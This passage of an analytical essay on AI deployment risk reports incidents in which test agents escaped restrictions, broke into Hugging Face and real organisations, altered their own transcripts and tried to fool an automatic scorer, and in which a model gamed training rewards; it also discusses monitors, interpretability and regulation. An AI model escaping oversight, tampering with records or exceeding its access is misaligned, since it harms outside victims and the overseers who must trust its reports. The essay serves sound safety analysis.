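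OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew at launch. Its formal evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who had tried the new version seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model at length before its release, said this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of their comments, but launched it because the users' reactions were positive.

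OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its pre-release evaluations measured it, and the safety tests that could block a launch were mostly about malicious users. The trial with users measured whether they liked the model, and people often like flattery. OpenAI suspects the training had a similar bias, because it had started to reward the model for answers users marked with a thumbs-up. This was one of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

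A feeling that something is slightly off is barely specific enough to count as evidence. If we define the hazard as sycophancy, the risk was undetected. But the decision-makers heard that the model's behaviour had changed for the worse and decided that wasn't a reason to wait. I think this was a discounted risk, though a much more forgivable one than *Challenger*. Roger Boisjoly couldn't put a number on his fears either, but he had photographs of the damage and a physical explanation for it.

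OpenAI noticed the problem within about two days of completing the release. It has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block launches over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. The models worked as *agents*, which carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI had tried to cut the agents off from the internet and mostly from one another, but they got around both restrictions. Hundreds of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and some broke into OpenAI's own research systems.

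The agents seem to have been trying to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which may be impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks shared ideas on an improvised message board. Outside investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

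The timeline below combines OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's longer technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and others reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled July's outage did not know about the board |
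| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the board | On-call staff decided not to stop the test |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service | Security staff closed one known weakness and rebuilt the service, and testing resumed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing, because it did not notice |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led to an investigation | It began stopping the tests and linked its agents to the break-in |

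OpenAI therefore took about nine days to discover the break-in, and about eight weeks from the first sign that its agents were escaping their restrictions. Hugging Face announced the attack first, on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's last clear chance to prevent the break-in came when it decided to resume testing after the outage. The message board was an undetected risk for the leaders in charge of the response. But agents had just overwhelmed an internal service, and the security team had found exposed credentials. OpenAI judged that its repairs had dealt with the problem, much as British officials did when they modified the Comet and put it back into service. If the risk is defined broadly enough to include these earlier problems, it was discounted. The on-call staff in June are easier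 to classify because they knew agents were using the board and decided that was no reason to stop.

OpenAI already had software that might have caught the agents. It used the software to check many of its models' written reasoning for bad behaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That may overstate what the software could have done at the time, because OpenAI later improved its monitoring using what it had learned from the incident.

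The main cause was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Carlsmith's framework is about the decision to deploy a system, but this model affected the outside world without anybody deciding to deploy it. The relevant decision was to run a test, which probably seemed much less important than a decision to deploy.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It paused part of the training of its newest models, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run. For the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At the *Challenger* teleconference, by contrast, the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe.

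### Anthropic's tests on machines that were online

OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests and stopped running the tests. By the following day it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). One model had published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

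Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But an outside company had built the test environments, and a misunderstanding between the two firms had left the machines online without either firm knowing. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and Anthropic's first search missed a fourth from January, which it found in August. Detection therefore took up to about seven months. It might have taken longer without OpenAI's public admission, which led to Anthropic's search within two days. By contrast, Transocean apparently never told its own crew on the *Deepwater Horizon* about its North Sea near miss.

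The open internet connection was an undetected risk but an avoidable one, which makes the case more like Grünenthal's than de Havilland's. Anthropic says that checking the connections beforehand or watching the tests live would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests had run, and had relied largely on one layer of defence.

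Much more was known about how the models might behave. NDTV reported in February that, according to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 had sent emails without permission during tests. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), Anthropic considered the risk from its models' own actions low but not negligible. In May the evaluation organisation METR published a study made with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Decoder says the study documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, in some cases by escaping test environments.

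Both companies had evidence that agents sometimes overstep, yet kept testing as if their restrictions would hold, so the general risk of overstepping looks discounted. "Undetected" is the fairer label for the specific risk of a model attacking real companies for hours, because Anthropic's earlier evidence concerned milder behaviour and its checks before release gave no warning of anything this serious.

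Anthropic also changed its view of the models. In July it thought they had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, and it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. In September, after more analysis, it withdrew part of this account. Its researchers had rerun the test of Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the malicious software, with stronger hints that the targets were real. The model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. It also ran new monitoring software on the old transcripts, but the software missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated.

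On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test. The institute had given it internet access on purpose, so a misconfigured machine does not explain this case.

Anthropic disclosed a milder group of incidents on 9 October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that submitted sensitive forms on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies, or worked around limits on their access. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal impact.

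In one case, Anthropic asked a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model submitted a tip to Philadelphia's police suggesting it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police. They learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, nearly twelve weeks later. Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

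The false tip seems closer to a discounted risk than the earlier break-ins do. The model was supposed to use real web pages, and Anthropic already knew that its models sometimes acted without permission. But Anthropic has not said whether the people who set up the task considered that the model might submit a form.

### A hazard that changed a release

Evidence that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was much better at hacking than earlier models convinced Anthropic's decision-makers to change their plans. In April 2026 they decided not to release it to the general public, and instead gave it to selected organisations to find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

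Models of this kind did not stay restricted for long. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

The outside research group Epoch AI questioned the size of the hazard in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that the public evidence showed a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but left it unclear whether the model was much better at finding them in practice. If the trend held, other developers would catch up by about the end of the year, so the restriction could give defenders only a few months' head start. As with the Citicorp Center, we can't tell how much harm the precaution prevented.

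Caution was also easier here than it might be with misalignment, because a hacking test can show what a model can do, and a company can describe the result as an achievement as well as a danger. Evidence that a model has the wrong aims is harder to get and more embarrassing to announce. Limiting who can use a model doesn't affect how the model behaves in tests before release, which is when the Claude models broke into real companies.

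Anthropic did respond to one sign of misalignment in the same model. In February it noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to game its training, for instance by adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks. Because this correction lost little work and came long before launch, it doesn't show what a company would do if it found a similar problem in a finished product.

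### What the companies' own accounts can't show

The table sorts the four main incidents. It leaves out Mythos Preview's restricted release, since Anthropic acted on that hazard.

| Case | Last preventable decision | Route | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Launch despite testers' unease | Discounted | Low: nobody had reported sycophancy |
| Hugging Face | Resume testing after the July outage | Discounted | Low: leaders did not know about the message board |
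| Claude break-ins | Run hacking tests without checking the connection | Undetected | Medium: milder misbehaviour was known |
| False police tip | Let a model practise on live web pages | Discounted | Low: Anthropic has not said whether anyone considered the risk |

Four cases from two companies are far too few to show how common each route is. The harm was also small compared with the earlier disasters, though not trivial for Hugging Face, where the agents gained full control of at least one server. The table omits developers that publish nothing, so it may make the more open companies look worse than their rivals.

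A bigger problem is that most of the evidence comes from the developers. The incriminating emails about Vioxx and the 737 MAX came out through lawsuits and a congressional investigation, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to publish. Anthropic's July account, which the company itself corrected, shows how unreliable an early version can be.

OpenAI let two METR staff members and a scientist from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, study the Hugging Face incident on its premises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explain that they had six days there, that OpenAI could remove non-public information, and that checking OpenAI's own report was outside their remit. They focused on the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July, so they did not examine what staff knew in May and June, the evidence most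 needed to apply the sorting test. METR has since agreed to investigate the Claude break-ins for at least eight weeks, and Anthropic will let its employees share confidential information.

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) think AI companies are drifting as NASA did. They would prefer something like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates independently of the industry and publishes its findings in full. Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena, which may also bring out more documents.

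None of the four cases is clearly an accepted risk. Both companies knowingly tested models without their usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, but they expected isolation to keep the tests harmless. If executives had thought a serious break-in was likely and continued anyway, they probably wouldn't have said so in a blog post.

The other missing case is a misaligned system that behaves well until it has a chance to do real damage. If it hid its aims successfully, there would be no incident to report. Forlini reports that some agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to fool the automatic scorer by altering records of what they had done. They left plenty of other evidence, though.

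## What the record implies for preventing dangerous AI deployment

A remedy for dangerous AI has to suit the reason the system would be deployed, which could be that its danger was undetected, discounted or accepted. A better test would have done little for *Columbia*'s crew, because the engineers already had an alarming result and explained it away. De Havilland's engineers saw nothing to object to in the Comet, so more courage to speak up would not have saved the passengers who died off Elba.

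| Route | What goes wrong | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected | Decision-makers have no specific evidence | Evaluations, interpretability, monitoring |
| Discounted | They have evidence but think it false, minor or dealt with | Stopping rules fixed in advance, protected dissent, an independent authority that can halt |
| Accepted | They believe the evidence and prefer to go ahead | Law, liability, agreements on pace |

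### Finding hazards

*Evaluations* test what an AI system does, *monitoring* checks its activity while it works, and *interpretability* research tries to explain what happens inside it. An evaluation finds a hazard only if the system reveals it during the test, which a capable misaligned system may not do.

Monitoring relies heavily on the reasoning that models write out as they work, and that reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring methods are new and have limits that researchers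 do not understand well.

Agents can also tamper with the record. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) cites METR's finding that the agents in the Hugging Face break-in had researched ways to alter their own transcripts, and had altered parts of about 7 per cent of those METR evaluated. The changes were small, but METR could not rule out having missed better forgeries.

Looking inside the model could get around both problems. A model represents what it is working on as long lists of numbers, called activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one AI model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description alone (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). The pair scores higher when the rebuilt numbers are closer to the originals, so the description has to carry information about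 the activation. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. Because the training doesn't directly reward accurate explanations, the researchers checked these findings by other means.

A simpler method is to train a small detector, called a probe, to recognise one kind of internal activity. The interpretability company Goodfire reports in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) that its probes can catch models as they cheat for reward.

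Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full account of how models work. Lindsey writes that it now concentrates on research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier. Anthropic already runs monitors based on interpretability tools, but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be its primary defence. Detection therefore seems to be improving for cheating and other misbehaviour that researchers know to look for. It is much harder to say how well it would work on a system hiding its aims, because nobody has a confirmed example to test it on.

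Developers could also make more use of the tools they have. OpenAI was not running its monitoring software on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Henry adds that, as far as the published reports show, nobody examined the main model's internal activity during the incident, and OpenAI later told METR that even its own researchers could no longer query that model. Anthropic did better after its first search missed a break-in. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a second search of roughly 481 million transcripts, which found no further cases as serious.

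### Acting on warnings

A stopping rule sets out, before any results are in, which results would halt the work. For example, a developer might decide that if a model attacks any computer outside a test, all similar tests will stop until somebody outside the team has established why. People can still argue that the rule is too strict, but they have to do so before there is a bad result to explain away.

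NASA's experience suggests that a stopping rule is weak if the people it restrains can waive it. Lawrence Mulloy imposed a launch constraint on the shuttle because of its damaged seals, then waived it six times in a row. A stopping rule also gives developers a reason not to run the test that would trigger it, so the rule has to list which tests are compulsory.

Barkett and colleagues recommend releasing AI systems in stages, with positive evidence of safety required before each new stage. Many staged releases instead continue unless somebody shows that something has failed, so cautious people have to prove danger, as Thiokol's engineers had to the night before *Challenger* flew. Barkett and colleagues would also separate the authority to halt a release from the authority to ship it.

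One proposal is for companies to record safety objections formally, answer them in writing and send the objections to someone outside the management chain that is under pressure to release. This could have helped before *Challenger*'s launch, but less with *Columbia*, whose managers had already heard about the foam. An anonymous, no-fault reporting system like the one in American aviation could spread lessons between companies, and Transocean's crews could have benefited from one before *Deepwater Horizon*.

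An outside authority helps counter discounting because its staff have not spent years getting used to the same anomalies. Barkett and colleagues think such an authority should not depend on developers for money or access. METR recently worked under much weaker terms. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, METR kept its conclusions, and both expected later reviews to have better access. By contrast, Frances Kelsey did not need Merrell's permission to publish her doubts about thalidomide, and she could keep the drug off the market.

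### Changing the incentives to proceed

Liability and agreements on pace affect different terms in the calculation at the start of this report. In that example, decision-makers who counted only a tenth of the harm would release a system with up to a 50 per cent chance of misalignment. Liability might make them count all of the harm, which would lower that threshold to about 7.5 per cent. If rivals agreed to wait too, each company would lose less by delaying. Raising the value of waiting from 2 to 8 would lower the threshold from 50 to 12.5 per cent without any change in liability.

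Liability is limited in a catastrophe because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. It also does little to deter people who believe their system is safe. In the same example, a company that puts the chance of misalignment at 1 per cent releases the system under either liability rule. The threat of lawsuits might make that company investigate more carefully, or make its staff more cautious about what they write down.

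A law can also let a regulator refuse permission, whatever the company believes or wants. Such a law can therefore address discounted risk as well as accepted risk, provided the regulator doesn't discount the risk too.

### Why the commonest route may not be the best target

It is tempting to count how many disasters came by each route and divide the effort accordingly. A small model shows why this can go wrong. Consider only systems that really are dangerous, and let

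- d be the probability that the developer detects the hazard,
- s be the probability that decision-makers discount the evidence once they have it,
- a be the probability that they override evidence they believe, and go ahead.

A dangerous system is stopped only when detection, belief and action all happen, so

probability of disaster = 1 − d(1 − s)(1 − a)

Suppose d = 0.5, s = 0.6 and a = 0.5. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Out of 100 dangerous systems, the developer fails to detect 50. It discounts the evidence about another 30. It believes the evidence about the remaining 20 but releases 10 of them anyway. It stops the other 10, so the probability of disaster is 0.90.

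| Change | Undetected | Discounted | Accepted | Stopped | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 0.90 |
| Perfect detection | 0 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0.80 |
| No discounting | 50 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 0.75 |
| No acceptance | 50 | 30 | 0 | 20 | 0.80 |
| Perfect detection and no discounting | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0.50 |

Undetected risk caused the most disasters, but perfect detection prevents only 10 of those 50. Decision-makers explain away the evidence about 30 of the systems and knowingly release another 10, so 40 disasters still happen. Ending the acceptance of known risks prevents the same number of disasters as perfect detection, although accepted risk caused only a fifth as many as undetected risk.

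The remedies reinforce one another for the same reason. Perfect detection alone stops 10 more systems and ending discounting alone stops 15 more, but together they stop 40 more. Better tests stop more systems at a company that believes the results. Modest improvements also reinforce one another. If the developer improves each of d, s and a by ten percentage points, it stops 8 more systems, while the gains from making each change alone add up to 6.5.

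The historical tally can't supply the missing numbers because it leaves out the disasters that people prevented. If we add one averted disaster to the twelve real ones, half of the decision-makers who believed the evidence stopped, and ending discounting would have prevented 4.5 of the twelve. If we add ten, it would have prevented about 8. Ending discounting prevents more disasters than either of the other remedies under both assumptions, but that result depends on a small and unrepresentative set of cases.

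For AI, detection may be the main difficulty. If developers have only a 5 per cent chance of detecting a system's hidden aims, then even a company that believes every warning and always acts on it will stop only 5 such systems in 100. For weaker systems that misbehave openly, getting people to act on warnings may help more than improving detection. Cost and feasibility also matter. Perfect detection may be impossible at any price, while a company can adopt a written stopping rule cheaply, although following it may be expensive.

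The three probabilities also affect one another. In a test after the *Columbia* accident, foam made a hole in a shuttle wing panel, which was much harder to dismiss than a computer estimate had been. A tool that produces evidence like that raises d and lowers s, but one that constantly gives false alarms may raise both, because people learn to ignore it.

In the model, a system goes ahead unless somebody finds something wrong with it. Putting the burden of proof on the developer, as the FDA did with thalidomide, can therefore also stop some systems with undetected risks, but it delays safe systems whose developers can't yet prove they are safe.

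Developers may also have to stop more than one dangerous system. To have an even chance of stopping all five of five such systems, they would need about an 87 per cent chance of stopping each one. If d, 1 − s and 1 − a were equal, each would then have to be more than 95 per cent.

### Wei Dai and the problems leaders can't see

Some safety work might do harm. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) calls a problem *legible* if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and *illegible* if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Dai argues that leaders are unlikely to release a system while they can see an unsolved problem, so solving a legible problem brings the release forward and leaves less time to work on illegible ones. Dai concludes that, for preventing an existential catastrophe, work on highly legible problems has little value or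 may be harmful, while making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

Suppose leaders will hold back a system until researchers solve its one obvious problem, and that researchers have a 10 per cent chance each year of solving an obscure one. If the obvious problem takes five years, there is a 59 per cent chance that the obscure one will still be unsolved at release. If extra effort cuts that to three years, the chance rises to 73 per cent.

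Engineers similarly dealt with every cause they suspected for the Comet airliner's crashes in 1954. Officials then no longer had a reason to keep the plane grounded, but the metal fatigue in its cabin remained.

One commenter on Dai's post doubted its main premise, which the commenter called the *halt assumption*, that decision-makers will want to stop if unsolved problems are plain to them. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Another commenter expected competition to drive leaders to release a system even if someone had clearly shown them a 20 per cent chance of catastrophic safety problems. A third thought the right incentives can make people miss problems that are perfectly understandable.

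In the model, the halt assumption puts both s and a close to zero for legible problems. The disasters give plenty of reason to doubt this. Roger Boisjoly's warning about cold seals was easy to understand, but Mulloy still thought the seals would hold. If leaders will release the system after three years whatever happens, extra work on the obvious problem makes the system safer and no longer brings the release forward.

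Dai replied that the argument can be restated to cover only problems that are likely to delay a release. This fixes the logic but narrows the conclusion, because if few problems delay releases, most work on legible problems doesn't have the drawback Dai describes. The restated argument still applies in some cases, since some evidence is visible enough to stop people, as LeMessurier's calculations for the Citicorp Center were.

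Other commenters complained that Dai gave no examples of illegible problems and might be sending scarce researchers towards obscure questions that others had neglected for good reason. Dai answered that readers would tend to dismiss any example as unreal, which would distract from the general point. Dai later published a list. Dai also considers the AI researcher Paul Christiano's argument that solving problems in current systems may build the knowledge needed for harder ones. This seems a serious objection, because the tools for finding obscure problems may come from work on obvious ones.

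Dai suggested in reply to a comment that the most important illegible problem may be that decision-makers don't realise they shouldn't rely only on the problems they can see. This may be Dai's most useful suggestion, because a leader who accepted it would treat an empty list of known problems as weak evidence of safety, particularly for a new technology. It is also easier to explain to a board than most of the obscure problems.

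### Are AI companies drifting?

Barkett and colleagues are less concerned with which problems leaders can understand than with how organisations get used to the ones they know about. They think AI companies are prone to the drift that Diane Vaughan described at NASA, and identify four causes:

- *Production pressure* makes safety work look like an obstacle, and shifts the burden of proof onto people who want to wait.
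- *False assurance from prior success* turns each uneventful release into an argument for the next one.
- *Structural secrecy* keeps safety researchers' concerns from the people who decide on releases.
- *Erosion of independent oversight* leaves companies to write, run and enforce their own safety tests.

They think these causes mostly appeared one at a time in the historical cases but appear together in AI companies, which are also young and have no mature safety standards to drift away from. A company could therefore complete every safety process it has promised and still release something dangerous.

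The paper acknowledges several limits to its argument. It uses *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX because investigators documented them so thoroughly. These cases illustrate how drift works, but not how often it ends in disaster. The full evidence of drift appears only after a failure. Researchers resigning in protest and companies revising their safety policies fit the theory, but they also fit organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. Engineers can measure an O-ring, but it is often unclear whether odd behaviour in an AI system is an anomaly. AI developers are also much more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were. The paper claims that awareness isn't enough, but admits that this is easier to assert than to verify.

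They propose a partial test. Changes to companies' safety policies should follow new safety information if the companies are learning, or follow competitors' moves and become more permissive if they are drifting. OpenAI's new rule on pausing after serious alerts followed a break-in and made its policy stricter, which counts as learning. But one rule from one company after an embarrassing incident is very little evidence, and nobody seems to have applied the test to the whole record of policy changes.

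The paper's account of Boeing is less convincing. It says that the company's engineers "knew the risks" and that its culture overrode them under commercial pressure. That sounds close to the knowing gamble the paper's own theory rejects, and most of the engineers' emails suggest they thought pilots would cope. Whether they gambled knowingly matters for the remedy, because people who think they are being careful may not see why a rule against recklessness applies to them.

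Their advice applies even without proof that a company is drifting, because an independent safety team is also useful at one that is learning. The weakness of NASA's safety office after *Challenger* suggests that independence is hard to add later.

### Competition and the calls to slow down

A company with excellent tests and engineers willing to raise concerns may still deploy a dangerous system if it expects a rival to do so. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the *prisoner's dilemma*. If each of two companies does better by racing, whatever the other does, both will race, even if they understand the danger and would both be better off slowing down together.

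On 28 July 2026, AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, and the programmer Simon Willison later reported 1,324. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They asked for the means to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

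Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September, and the four biggest AI developers endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House later that month. But *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) notes that eleven weeks after Amodei's essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

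Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, then outlined possible legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and VandeHei and Allen describe its main provisions, which cover all three routes:

- Developers would assess the risks of models they use internally as well as those they release.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the most advanced models, and the government could block a training run as well as a release.
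- Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies with access like an employee's, much as bank examiners do.
- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next.
- A regulator would hold back models that crossed set levels of capability without matching safeguards.

The recent incidents suggest what a waiting period might catch. OpenAI took about nine days to notice the Hugging Face break-in, so a 60-day wait would probably have been long enough. Anthropic took about seven months to find the earliest of the Claude break-ins, so even a 90-day wait would have been too short without a better search. Parekh reports that Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which leaves little time for slow discoveries.

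Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are so large. Amodei believes that developers can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This promise restates the halt assumption. It may well be sincere, but managers at NASA and Boeing would probably have promised the same, and they kept going because they never came to believe the danger was serious. That is a good reason to support Amodei's proposals for outside evaluators and the power to block training.

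David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would serve the companies it was supposed to restrain. Sacks argued that large developers can afford audits but makers of small custom models cannot. Exempting weaker models would address much of this objection, but it would not satisfy the safety advocates who, as VandeHei and Allen point out, worry about small models that anyone can download and modify.

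Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition makes the risks worse but questions whether the industry should police itself when Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company has an interest in rules that slow its rivals. That is a reason for someone else to write the rules, but it doesn't show that slower development is a bad idea.

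Some safety advocates think Anthropic has asked for too little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that a draft bill leaked from the company in October was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Amodei now wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and says compliance should not shield companies from liability. On the same day that Amodei published his proposal, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits that rise only as developers prove their safeguards. Parekh points out that they did not say who would enforce the limits.

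A company may be able to do more alone than the prisoner's dilemma suggests. Anthropic recently postponed some releases and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, and OpenAI paused training its most capable models in September. These delays show that developers can tolerate losing weeks. It is less clear whether one could tolerate losing a year while its rivals continued, and the companies may soon face that choice. VandeHei and Allen write that many employees at both companies believe their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. If the companies' leaders come to agree but release the models anyway to keep up with rivals, the danger will be an accepted risk.
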